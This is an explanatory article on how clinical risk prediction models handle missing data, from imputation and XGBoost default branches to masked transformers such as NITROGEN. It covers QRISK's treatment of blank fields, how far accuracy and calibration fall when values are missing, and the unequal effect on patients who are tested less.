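Even a large dataset may have too few patients with a given pattern of missing values to fit a separate submodel for them. Tsvetanova and colleagues used the records of 6,600 lung-surgery patients to predict death within 90 days from 12 predictors. A measurement of lung function was missing for 1,208 patients, 40 of whom died. A submodel for these patients would have at most 40 deaths from which to estimate the weights of the other 11 predictors. When a pattern is too rare, developers can fit the submodel to everyone who has the remaining predictors, but its predictions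 then don't use the fact that the others are missing.

Decision trees can handle the missing value without a substitute or a separate model. A tree sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, such as whether the ratio is above 5, and uses the rate of disease in each group as its prediction. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small trees, gives each question a default branch for patients who lack the answer. During development, it tries both branches for these patients and keeps the one that fits the outcomes better.

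Suppose 1,000 patients reach the cholesterol question, with these invented results:

| Cholesterol ratio | Patients | Later had a heart attack or stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Above 5 | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Missing | 400 | 28 (7%) |

The rate among untested patients is closer to the rate in the low-ratio group, so the default branch leads there. The combined group has 48 cases among 800 patients, so the man's predicted risk is 6%. His BMI doesn't affect which branch he takes here, although later splits may use it. An older technique, the surrogate split, uses another predictor to choose the branch. If a BMI above 30 divides patients in nearly the same way as a ratio above 5, the tree uses BMI whenever the ratio is missing.

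Some tree programs also assign a default branch when the development data had no gaps. For example, scikit-learn, a popular software library, sends a patient with a missing value down whichever branch had more patients in development. A tree model built entirely on complete records can therefore return a prediction for an incomplete one, even though its developers had no data on whether that branch suits such patients.

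### Why development and deployment should match

The statistician Matthew Sperrin and colleagues warned in 2020 that developers may handle missing data one way when building a model and another way when doctors use it. This mismatch causes errors in the toy formula. Its weights come from patients with measured cholesterol, so the cholesterol term includes the part of BMI's effect that works through cholesterol. When the software enters 4.4 for every untested man, the prediction loses that part. A model developed with averages in the gaps would have given BMI more weight to compensate.

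In simulations by Tsvetanova and colleagues, models that filled gaps with averages when deployed had worse calibration if their developers had handled gaps in any other way, whatever had caused the gaps. For models that doctors would use only with complete records, multiple imputation that included the outcome was generally the best way to handle gaps during development, but it did not work well when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself.

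The bias in a model's published accuracy depended mainly on how researchers filled gaps in the validation data, and much less on how the original developers had handled missing values. The simulated models had only two predictors, one of them always complete, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. Some mismatches between the development and validation methods did little harm. In the lung-surgery data, regression imputation and multiple imputation gave nearly the same results in validation.

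For models that must accept missing values, the researchers recommend regression imputation or pattern submodels, because developers can publish the formulas without sharing patient data. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, add that the imputation models should come from the development data, since refitting them on new patients biases performance estimates. They also found that developers need more patients when data are missing. In some simulations, a model needed twice the standard minimum number of patients to perform as well as one developed on complete data.

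### How QRISK treats blank fields

QRISK handles missing values differently in development and in use, a mismatch these researchers warn about. The cholesterol ratio was recorded for only 39.8% of the women and 37.9% of the men in QRISK3's development data. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation with the outcome included, and used multiple imputation again in validation. They also accepted cholesterol results from after a patient had entered the study, if the patient had not yet developed heart disease or started statins. A calculator has no access to future results. It fills a blank with the average for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that QRISK would ideally have separate models for complete and incomplete records, which developers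 seldom provide.

QRISK3's rules for other missing values vary in how well they match the way its developers handled those values. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* reports that QRISK3 assumes a patient of unknown ethnicity is white. This is consistent with how the model was built, because the developers put white patients and those of unrecorded ethnicity in one group, although the group's weight is an average over a mixed population. QRISK3 also assumes that a patient of unknown smoking status is a non-smoker, but the developers imputed missing smoking status. Among men whose smoking status was recorded, 51% smoked or used to. If the other men were similar, the assumption would be wrong for about half of them.

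Filling gaps with averages appears to have a modest effect compared with other modelling choices. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* looked at women with a risk of 9 to 10% in a model with QRISK2's predictors. After the researchers added further predictors, region and calendar year, 95% of these women had risks between 4.6% and 15.5%. Replacing the averages with random plausible values widened the range only slightly, to 4.4% to 16.3%. The researchers nevertheless call this uncertainty avoidable, since doctors could measure the real values.

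QRISK can also go wrong when the information is in the record but the software fails to read it. In 2016 the company TPP found errors in the QRISK2 calculator built into SystmOne, its record system for GPs. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), confirmed that the cause was faulty mapping of clinical codes and that scores could be too high or too low. According to TPP's explanation in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes had been left out of the tool, and the company then made mistakes translating QRISK2's codes into the different set that SystmOne used. If QRISK2 counted unrecorded conditions as absent, as QRISK3 does, it would also have counted a recorded condition as absent when the calculator did not recognize its code.

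The errors went back to 2009. TPP said most of the score changes were too small to affect treatment, but GPs still had to review the affected patients. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) offered practices £6.50 per patient, at TPP's expense. The fault arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the medical record or used the scores to search for patients at risk. According to the official letter to practices in Pulse's *In full*, doctors who cleared the fields and typed in the information themselves avoided the error.

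## Neural networks that accept incomplete records

A neural network calculates a probability in several layers. In the first layer, each unit (a neuron) adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, as logistic regression does:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

The neuron passes this sum through a simple curve, the next layer uses those outputs as its inputs, and the last layer gives the probability. Software usually stores a missing value as NaN, short for "not a number", and any sum that contains NaN is also NaN. Every neuron in the first layer of a standard network uses every input, so a single missing blood test prevents the network from giving a probability.

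Skipping the term for a missing measurement has the same effect as entering zero. Developers usually rescale each measurement so that its average is zero, in which case skipping the term amounts to filling the gap with the average.

### Intervals and pruned inputs

In 1994 Hisao Ishibuchi and colleagues proposed replacing a missing value with the interval of all values it could take. Suppose a single neuron estimates the risk of dementia from memory impairment and a protein in the spinal fluid, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 1.5 and 2 and a bias of −2. For a patient with a memory impairment of 0.8 and no protein result, the weighted sum plus the bias lies between −0.8 and 1.2, so the estimated risk lies between 31% and 77%. The method needs no guess about the protein, but it treats unlikely values the same as likely ones. With several predictors missing, the interval soon covers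 almost every probability.

Kia, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2022), in *PROMISSING*, dropped the absent value's contribution and also shrank the bias. If a patient has q of the p predictors, the neuron calculates

a = (sum of wᵢxᵢ over the observed predictors) + (q/p) × b

With two of three predictors present, a bias of −1.5 becomes −1.0. A complete record gives the ordinary sum, and an empty record gives zero. Unlike filling in averages, shrinking the bias gives the network information about how many values are missing, but not about which ones. For example, a patient of average age with no memory score produces the same first-layer sums as a patient with an average memory score and no recorded age.

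The researchers tried the method on 376 patients with psychotic disorders, predicting who would be in remission after four weeks on an antipsychotic drug. The data had real gaps, with 13% of the values missing and only 17 patients with complete records. Pruning gave an AUROC of 0.67, about the same as imputing each missing value from the most similar patient (0.66). Discarding incomplete predictors gave 0.61.

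### Hiding inputs during training

Developers can also train a network to handle missing data by hiding some of its inputs at random, so that it learns to predict from the rest. One example is the dementia model that Xue, Kowshik and colleagues (2024) described in *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*. They used data on 51,269 participants from nine datasets, with 391 predictors in addition to brain scans. The model gives separate probabilities for normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment, dementia and ten possible causes of dementia.

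Each time a patient's record comes up in training, the software picks a random number between one and the number of available predictors, keeps that many at random and hides the rest. A record with all 391 predictors is therefore as likely to keep 5 of them as 300. If the software had hidden each predictor with a 50% chance, such a record would nearly always have kept between 165 and 225, and the network would have trained on almost no very short records.

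*MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alzheimer's model trained with whole types of data hidden. The model takes a structural brain scan, a diffusion scan that shows the condition of the brain's white matter, and clinical data consisting of cognitive test scores and a genetic risk factor. During training, the software drops the structural scan 10% of the time, the diffusion scan 30% and the clinical data 5%. The same network can then run on any of the seven possible combinations. The researchers describe this as working without imputation, but that is true only when a whole type of data is missing. When a single cognitive score is missing, the software fills in the average, and one of the four scores was missing for 36% of the training patients.

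Hiding values can also be used in a preliminary stage of training that needs no diagnoses. In Xiang and Restrepo's *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026), the network learns to reconstruct observed values that the software has hidden. The part of the network that summarizes the patient receives neither the hidden values nor the missing ones. The method beat strong alternatives on several clinical tasks in two datasets, and the researchers conclude that a network can learn from incomplete records without first recovering the missing values. GapNet, a 2022 method that hides no values, trains a separate network for each group of predictors on the patients who have every predictor in that group, then joins the networks and fine-tunes the result on complete records.

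Hiding values at random during training affects which probability the network learns. The software chooses the hidden values without regard to the patient, so they are missing completely at random. If the original records were complete, the network would learn the missingness-unconditional probability. But real training records have their own gaps, which may carry information about the diagnosis. When the two kinds of gap look identical in the input, the network learns an average of the two target probabilities, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Gidwani and colleagues leave modelling the reasons for missing diffusion scans to future work.

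### Attention masks

Xue's model and most of the newer ones are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can turn each predictor into a token, a list of numbers that represents the predictor's identity and value. It then uses an operation called attention to update every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens. A mask can set the weight of an absent predictor to zero. Masking single predictors this way requires each to have its own token. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) uses this arrangement for the clinical data of cancer patients.

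Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer’s disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, presented a network called NITROGEN, which takes its masking formula from an earlier model, NAIM:

Attention = ReLU(softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) + Mᵀ) V

The network calculates a query, a key and a value from each token, and these form the rows of Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ/√d, where d is the length of a query, scores how much each token should contribute to the update of each other token. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides by the total, which gives weights that sum to 1. M contains 0 in the column of every predictor that is present and −∞ in the column of every absent one. Since e to the power of −∞ is zero, an absent predictor gets no weight. The flipped mask Mᵀ puts −∞ in the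 absent predictor's own row, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then clears that row.

In this example, the three predictors are age, memory and the spinal-fluid protein, and the protein is missing. The value is 1 for age and 2 for memory, and the scores are as follows.

| Token being updated | Scores for age, memory, protein | Weights after M | Weights after Mᵀ and ReLU | Result |
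|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1, 0, 1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 1.27 |
| Memory | 0, 1, 2 | 0.27, 0.73, 0 | 0.27, 0.73, 0 | 1.73 |
| Protein | 0, 0, 3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The masks divide the weight that the protein would have had between age and memory. Without them, a placeholder of 0 for the protein would take 67% of the weight in the memory row, and the result would be 0.58 instead of 1.73.

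A network that masks missing values can still learn from which values are missing. A protein result changes the other tokens whenever it is present, so the network can learn that patients without one have a different risk. Its predictions can therefore depend on doctors' reasons for ordering the test, even if it imputes nothing. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues note that their measure of a predictor's importance reflects both its values and when it is missing.

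NITROGEN also has a layer that combines information across patients. It treats each patient's whole record as one token and applies attention across the batch, the group of patients processed together (128 at a time in training). The layer is meant to make predictions from incomplete records more stable by drawing on similar patients. The formula implies that a patient's prediction can depend on who else is in the batch, and that the layer would not help a clinic that enters one patient alone.

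### Tests with data removed on purpose

Xue and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 on their test patients for distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia. To see how the model handled gaps, they took records from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, their largest source, and removed various combinations of MRI scans, neuropsychological tests, a rating scale for Parkinson's disease, and questionnaires on depression, psychiatric symptoms and everyday activities. They write that the model "consistently produced reliable scores", but they show the resulting AUROCs in a diagram and do not state in the text how much each removal reduced accuracy.

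*AI predicts disease when medical data is missing* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 medRxiv preprint on a transformer that treats each blood protein as a token and omits the missing ones. The researchers trained it on data from 53,014 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and then cut the number of proteins from 2,920 to 1,460. The median AUROC across 144 diseases fell from 0.679 to 0.637. Refitting only the final, disease-specific part of the model to the reduced data raised the median to 0.673.

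Most of the loss, then, came from using a model fitted to the full set of proteins on half of it, rather than from losing the information in the missing proteins. The same kind of mismatch between development and deployment harms simpler models. The median does not show that performance stayed stable for heart, kidney and metabolic diseases but varied widely for autoimmune ones.

Gidwani and colleagues hid each type of data in turn for 474 people kept out of training. The task was again to separate normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each group, averaged across the three groups. Guessing would score 33%. With all the available data, the model scored 68.2%. Hiding the diffusion scans barely changed the score (68.3%), and hiding both kinds of scan reduced it only to 66.6%. The model scored about 58% with the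 scans but no clinical data, and 39% with the diffusion scan alone.

A small ordinary network that used only the clinical data scored 70.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the full model's score. The model tolerates the loss of its scans mainly because they add little to its accuracy. Cognitive scores, by contrast, partly determine the diagnosis it has to predict. An earlier version also took a clinical dementia rating as an input, but the researchers removed it after recognizing that it partly revealed the diagnosis.

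### Tests on real gaps

Xue and colleagues also tested their model on two datasets not used in training. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American research project, lacked about 69% of the data in the main source, and the AUROC was 0.91. The Framingham Heart Study, which follows residents of a Massachusetts town, had 94% fewer predictors, and the AUROC was 0.68. In Framingham, the model's predicted probability of dementia did not differ significantly between people with normal cognition and those with some impairment. The participants also differed from the training patients in other ways, so the missing predictors may not explain the whole drop.

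In *Paying attention to cardiac surgical risk*, Penny-Dimri, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) trained an attention network on 153,932 Australian heart operations with 41 predictors, then tested it on 7,343 operations at a Boston hospital whose database contained only 14 of those predictors. The network's AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.78. XGBoost, which uses the much older method of sending absent values down default branches, also scored 0.78. Logistic regression scored 0.75 when the researchers trained it only on predictors found in both databases, and 0.73 when they filled the gaps using chained equations.

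The Boston gap was real, but it was the same for every patient because the database did not contain the other 27 predictors. Such a gap carries no information about an individual's health, unlike a doctor's decision not to order a test. The result is useful to a hospital that records fewer predictors than the one where a model was built, but it doesn't show how the network would handle informative missingness.

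NITROGEN's data had gaps of both kinds. Its predictors are age, sex, education, the number of copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, three spinal-fluid proteins, and the thickness of many regions of the cortex, measured by MRI. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues trained it on ADNI, which supplied 7,858 scans of 1,776 people. Of these records, 70% lacked spinal-fluid results. They then tested it, without further training, on OASIS-3, an American dataset with 2,675 scans of 1,078 people, and AIBL, an Australian one with 1,286 scans of 684 people. Neither had any spinal-fluid results, and AIBL also lacked data on education.

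They compared NITROGEN with six other models on telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition:

| Dataset | Data absent for everyone | AUROC across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI (held-out patients) | None | 0.913–0.935 |
| AIBL | Spinal-fluid proteins, education | 0.901–0.918 |
| OASIS-3 | Spinal-fluid proteins | 0.689–0.719 |

The researchers point to differences in recruitment to explain the models' poor results on OASIS-3, which recruited many people at a very early stage, before symptoms. AIBL recruited in much the same way as ADNI. Missing data cannot be the main reason, because AIBL lacked more data than OASIS-3 and the models did almost as well on it as on ADNI. On the harder task of separating normal cognition from any impairment, the models scored 0.748 to 0.802 on ADNI and 0.639 to 0.700 on OASIS-3.

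Tree-based models had the highest AUROCs on ADNI, but their probabilities were too extreme. NITROGEN and NAIM were better calibrated. Every model was less well calibrated on OASIS-3, where NITROGEN had the smallest calibration error. At the standard threshold of 50%, NITROGEN detected 83% of Alzheimer's cases in ADNI and 70% in AIBL, where XGBoost detected 61%.

Gidwani and colleagues also used OASIS-3, with 1,048 people and no diffusion scans. Their model separated normal cognition from impairment with an AUROC of 0.889. This is far above NITROGEN's results on the same data, probably because the model uses cognitive test scores and NITROGEN does not. The researchers call their result the clearest evidence that their handling of missing data works. It shows that the network can run at a site without diffusion scans, but this was an easy test, because hiding those scans on ADNI had not reduced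 the model's performance. The model was much less successful at sorting people into three groups, with a balanced accuracy of 52%.

### Predictions from almost nothing

None of these teams reports how much data a record must contain before its network should give a prediction, and Yesil's summary of the protein study doesn't mention a minimum either. Xue and colleagues suggest that a GP could enter observations and a few cognitive test results to get a first probability, which a memory clinic would later revise with scans and fuller testing. They include records cut down to a single predictor when training their network. MEMOIR-VLM accepts a diffusion scan alone, although its answers are then only slightly better than guesses.

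Penny-Dimri and colleagues state that their network can run with "1 or more features available", and they plot the predicted risk of death from age alone, or from a single kidney test. The curves go in sensible directions, with risk rising steeply from about age 70, but the probabilities are far too high. Their example patient at average risk has a predicted 50% probability of death, although only 2% of the Boston patients died. They had trained the network on rebalanced data, in which deaths were much more common than in reality. The network's Brier score was 0.22, whereas predicting 2% for everyone would have scored about 0.02. The network can rank patients by risk, but doctors shouldn't read its output as a probability of death.

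Balancing the outcomes in the training data affects predictions more as a record gets shorter. If gaps carry no information, the prediction from an empty record should equal the overall rate of the outcome. Kia and colleagues removed the 12 types of data one by one from the 17 complete psychosis records. A network that relied on imputation kept giving definite predictions, while the pruning network's predictions moved towards 50%. The researchers present this as a model's equivalent of "I do not know". However, 67% of the patients in the study went into remission, so the right prediction from an empty record would have been 67%. The pruning network settled near 50% because the researchers had balanced the two outcomes in its training data.

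Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues tested models on nearly empty records by hiding everything except the thickness of one region at the front of the left temporal lobe. Most models still ranked patients fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.77 on ADNI and 0.83 to 0.87 on AIBL. But at the standard 50% threshold, most of the models gave every patient the same diagnosis, a failure that the AUROC alone would not reveal. NITROGEN classified everyone as having Alzheimer's disease, although 88% of the AIBL records in this test came from people with normal cognition.

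### NITROGEN's uncertainty rule

Two patients can receive the same probability even though one has had every test and the other lacks an important one. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues therefore added a rule that increases the stated uncertainty according to which types of data are absent. It starts from the entropy of the prediction:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the probability is 50% and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. To measure how important each predictor is, the researchers shuffled its values among patients and recorded how much the predictions changed. They averaged these results within each type of data and scaled them so that the types add up to 1. The adjusted uncertainty is

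H(p) × (1 + 0.4 × total importance of the absent types)

If the result is above 0.9, the software withholds the prediction. Suppose the probability of Alzheimer's is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.88. With complete data, the software reports the prediction. If the spinal-fluid results are missing and have an importance of 0.10 (an invented figure), the uncertainty rises to 0.88 × 1.04 = 0.92, and the software withholds the prediction.

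The researchers tested the rule on 882 ADNI records, and the model was correct on 86.2% of them. Using the plain entropy, the software kept 774 predictions, of which 89.3% were correct. With the adjustment, it kept 756, of which 90.0% were correct. These figures imply that the adjustment removed 18 more predictions, 7 wrong and 11 right. This small gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the factor of 0.4 using the same records. Spinal-fluid results were the only type of data that ADNI records often lacked, so the test could hardly show whether the rule distinguishes important gaps from unimportant ones.

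The importance of each data type is an average over all patients, so the rule does not account for whether a missing test could change a particular patient's diagnosis. The rule also multiplies the entropy, so it has little effect on predictions that are already confident. Because the importances add up to 1, the adjustment can raise the uncertainty by at most 40%. If the predicted probability is above about 84% or below about 16%, the uncertainty stays under the cut-off even when every type of data is missing.

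## How much accuracy is lost, and for which patients

Researchers measure the effect of missing data by deleting values from records with known outcomes and checking how much worse the predictions become. They have tested many kinds of models this way, besides the neural networks described above, and have compared the common ways of filling in missing values. Fewer studies examine which patients the errors affect.

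### An early test in breast cancer

Radiologists describe mammograms in a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). In *Impact of missing data in evaluating artificial neural networks*, Markey, Tourassi and colleagues (2006) trained a neural network on complete BI-RADS descriptions to predict whether a breast lesion was malignant, then tested it on incomplete ones, using three methods to estimate the missing values. A constraint satisfaction network, which needs no separate estimates, gave similar results.

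A network of this second type learns how findings and diagnoses occur together, and treats the diagnosis as one more unknown value to fill in. Tourassi, Lo and Markey (2003), in *Validation of a constraint satisfaction neural network for breast cancer diagnosis*, developed one on 500 patients and tested it on 1,030 others, of whom 358 had cancer. The AUROC was 0.84 for patients with complete clinical findings and 0.80 for those with some missing. The margins of error overlap, and because the findings were missing from the original records, the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Deleting values on purpose avoids this second problem, since accuracy is measured on the same patients with and without those values.

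### Removing values from hospital and diabetes records

Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, used 14 measurements from 7,214 intensive-care patients to predict survival. They deleted 25% or 50% of the values at random, separately in the development and test records, then paired five ways of filling the gaps with five types of predictive model. AUROC fell as more values were missing, and gaps in the test records lowered it far more than gaps in the development records. This makes sense because a model can learn how a measurement relates to survival from the patients who have it, but has only one record to use when predicting for a new patient.

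The choice of imputation method made little difference to accuracy in the clinical datasets. Filling gaps with averages gave the lowest AUROC for the intensive-care patients but did about as well as the best method on COVID-19 records with naturally occurring gaps. Flexible models can apparently compensate for poor estimates of missing values, as Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem predicts. However, in simulated data where every predictor was equally important, some accurate models trained on poorly filled records overstated the importance of certain predictors. Such a model could mislead a doctor about which measurements led to a prediction.

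Simple methods also did well in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* (Berkelmans, Read and colleagues, 2022), which compared five ways of handling missing data in heart-risk prediction. The study used records from 419,533 people in a Swedish diabetes register and 226,953 in a Scottish one. The c-statistic, a version of AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, was about 0.82 in Sweden and 0.74 in Scotland with every method. The methods differed only when age, the most important predictor, was deleted from randomly chosen records. The researchers consider median imputation adequate as long as the most important predictors are present.

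An earlier reading may be the best substitute for a missing value when staff measure a patient repeatedly. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) studied 886 children on ventilators and predicted whether each would be successfully off the machine 12 hours later. About 18% of the original data were missing, so they first filled those gaps. They then deleted about 10%, 18% or 36% of the values, under five assumptions about why values go missing. The amount deleted affected performance more than the assumed reason did.

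Carrying forward each child's last recorded value generally worked best, improving on other imputation methods by an average of 1.3% across the models and measures. Intensive-care staff tend to repeat a measurement when they expect it to change, so a value they haven't repeated is often still roughly right. The study's design favoured this method, because the researchers had built the complete dataset partly by interpolating between each child's own readings, but the method was still among the best when they looked only at values that staff had actually recorded. The researchers did not report calibration, and they gave extra weight to the rarer outcome when training the models, which usually distorts predicted probabilities.

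In *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted 10% to 90% of the values in three clinical datasets and then predicted survival. They compared eight imputation methods, from medians to neural networks. AUROC generally declined as the missing rate rose, and most steeply when gaps were completely random. However, in the other conditions the software deleted values from only half of the predictors, so the same nominal rate left more of each record intact. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that random gaps are the most harmful kind.

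The methods that best reconstructed the deleted values did not reliably give the best predictions. GAIN, a neural method, had the largest reconstruction errors but still ranked fairly well on AUROC in some conditions. Imputation usually beat XGBoost's default branches, particularly when few values were missing. However, the imputed records went to a random forest, a different tree-based model, so part of the difference in AUROC may come from the model rather than the handling of missing values.

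### How AUROC can hold while calibration fails

Most of these studies measure the loss of accuracy mainly by AUROC, which can fail to reflect a serious error. In an invented example, a model uses one symptom and one blood test. The disease affects 4% of patients who have neither the symptom nor an abnormal test, 10% of those with the symptom alone, 20% of those with an abnormal test alone and 40% of those with both. Of a hospital's 2,000 patients, half have the symptom, and a quarter of each half would have an abnormal test. In total, 255 have the disease. If the hospital does not offer the test, it can either use a model fitted without the test or enter every result as normal. The two options give the following results.

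| What the model uses | Predicted risk without the symptom | Predicted risk with the symptom | Cases predicted | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom and real test result | 4% or 20% | 10% or 40% | 255 | 0.75 | 0.098 |
| Symptom only, model fitted without the test | 8% | 17.5% | 255 | 0.61 | 0.109 |
| Symptom, every test entered as normal | 4% | 10% | 140 | 0.61 | 0.113 |

Without the test results, the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.61. No method of handling the missing results can reverse this loss, because the symptom doesn't help predict the test result. Entering every missing result as normal leaves the AUROC at 0.61, since patients with the symptom still rank above those without it. But the model then predicts only 140 cases, when there are 255. If doctors treated patients with a predicted risk above 15%, they would treat none of the 1,000 people with the symptom, whose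 actual risk is 17.5%.

The AUROC holds steady here because every patient lacks the test. If only some patients lacked it, entering normal results for them would also rank them too low relative to tested patients, and the AUROC would fall.

The Brier score is not much better at revealing the fault. It rises only from 0.109 to 0.113, because most of the score reflects how hard the disease is to predict. Zhang and colleagues may be right that the imputation methods differed only modestly in calibration, but the similar Brier scores they base this on, which ranged from 0.107 to 0.169, are weak evidence.

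Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, found the same pattern in simulations. Each dataset had two predictors and 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome. The researchers removed one predictor from 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of patients and varied what determined which patients were missing it. They present detailed results for 50%.

Some of the simulations used the outcome to fill gaps in the development data but left it out for new patients, whose outcomes are not yet known. The resulting models were much worse calibrated than models from simulations that left the outcome out at both stages, though the Brier scores differed only marginally. With multiple imputation, the better-calibrated models had less accurate weights. Weights that correctly describe how real measurements relate to the disease are not necessarily the best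 ones to apply to estimates of missing measurements.

### Why no percentage marks a safe limit

Zhang and colleagues observe that there is little practical guidance on when imputation becomes unreliable. In their experiments, gaps in informative predictors reduced performance much more than gaps in other predictors. This suggests that a hospital could not set a reliable limit based only on the percentage of a record that is missing, such as withholding predictions above 30%.

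Auger, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning detects hidden treatment response patterns*, give an extreme case. They simulated a trial with 1,000 patients and seven variables, three of which (X, Y and Z) determined who would respond to the treatment. XGBoost correctly predicted the response of 97.8% of patients when it had all seven variables, but only 69.4% when Z was missing. Predicting that nobody would respond would have been right for 56.3% of patients, so losing Z removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over that rule.

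In this scenario the investigators had never collected Z, so the model was trained without it and the drop in accuracy measures lost information. A model trained with Z and then used on a record missing it could do even worse. The researchers also added up to 10,000 variables that had no effect on the response, and the model with Z remained just as accurate. A record containing all 10,000 of these variables but not Z would be 99.99% complete.

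Even Z decides the response only for patients with X of 90 or lower and Y between 50 and 90. For all other patients, the response is the same whether Z is present or absent. A percentage cannot show in which records a blank field matters.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how well the rest of the record predicts the missing value. If two predictors have a correlation of r, a straight-line estimate of one from the other explains r² of its variation. The correlation in Sisk and colleagues' simulations was 0.4, so the recorded predictor explained only 16% of the variation in the missing one. A correlation of 0.9 would have explained 81%. On the children's ward, Digitale and colleagues found that carrying a value forward was most accurate for measurements that changed slowly. In the simulations in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, which were based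 on falls among older adults, 45% to 60% of the missing yes-or-no values were filled in incorrectly, about the same error rate as random guessing.

A third factor is whether the model was developed on data with similar gaps. In the blood-protein study that Yesil summarized, removing half the proteins reduced accuracy, but most of that loss disappeared once the researchers refitted part of the model.

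A model trained on incomplete records can also be inaccurate on complete ones. Sisk and colleagues simulated gaps that depended on the outcome and gave the model an indicator of which values were missing. It ranked patients with incomplete records better than a model with complete data did, because the gaps were informative, but it underestimated the average risk when records were complete. In the earlier brain-injury example, such a model would learn a risk of 4.7% for patients who can answer the question. If staff then got an answer for everyone, perhaps from relatives, the model would still predict 4.7%, although 10% of the patients had an injury. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* demonstrates a similar effect with synthetic data.

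A usable limit on missing data would have to specify which combinations of predictors may be absent. Developers could find it by deleting each combination from the validation records and checking both calibration and AUROC.

### Patients with less access to care

People who have difficulty getting care tend to have less complete medical records. Some go without appointments, and others visit several clinics, so no single record contains their whole history. Emily Getzen and Qi Long studied how these gaps affect disease prediction in their 2023 paper, *Mining for Equitable Health*.

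Nobody knows how much is missing from a real record, so the team deleted different amounts of data from existing records to imitate different levels of access to care. They deleted related entries together because, if only a diabetes diagnosis is removed, an insulin prescription still reveals the disease. A patient who never saw a doctor would have neither entry, nor any other that reveals it.

The models performed poorly for patients with less access to care, and the damage was worse for Black patients than for white patients. Getzen and Long report strong disparities in predicting future diagnoses of high blood pressure and diabetes. They also found that existing methods underestimate the effect on fairness because they don't account for the links between entries. The same criticism applies to several of the experiments above, which deleted individual values at random and so left behind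 clues that a missed appointment would have removed. However, Getzen and Long chose how much data to delete, so their results show how unequal records can affect predictions, but not how large the difference is in any particular hospital.

### Diseases that nobody tested for

Unequal testing affects the diagnoses a model learns from, as well as its predictors. Developers often label patients without a test result as disease-free. If doctors test one group less than another with the same risk, more sick people in the less-tested group are therefore labelled as healthy, a problem that Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) analysed in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*.

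Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, without regard to who is ill, and the test is always right. The records will contain 80 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A model that can distinguish the groups, even indirectly, such as by address, will estimate the risk at 8% in the first and 4% in the second, although the true risk is 10% in both.

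Validation on similar records would not expose the error, because undiagnosed patients would be labeled healthy there too, and the model would look perfectly calibrated in both groups. Filling in missing predictors would not help either, because the error is in the recorded outcome. Researchers could detect it only by testing people whom doctors had not chosen to test, or by following them until the disease became apparent.

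The test may also be one of the model's predictors. *Potential source of bias in AI models* examines this problem using lactate tests in sepsis patients. Staff who test more often have more chances to find an abnormal value, so two equally ill patients can have different recorded results. Entering a normal value for a test nobody ordered is common practice but, according to the article, probably introduces bias. The article also cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 risk-prediction tools based on electronic records did not account for missing data.

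### Whether imputation narrows the difference between groups

A method that is accurate on average can be much less accurate for a small group. Suppose 90% of the recorded cholesterol ratios come from a group that averages 4.0 and 10% from a group that averages 5.0. The overall average is 4.1. Filling gaps with this average overstates the ratio by 0.1 for a typical patient in the large group and understates it by 0.9 for a typical patient in the small group. Using a separate average for each group would remove this error if the untested members of each group resemble the tested ones.

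*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) used simulations in which each patient group had its own pattern of missing values. The choice of imputation strategy affected how accurately missing values were filled in for each group, and it could also change the gap in prediction accuracy between groups. Developers who compare strategies only on the whole population could therefore choose one that widens this gap.

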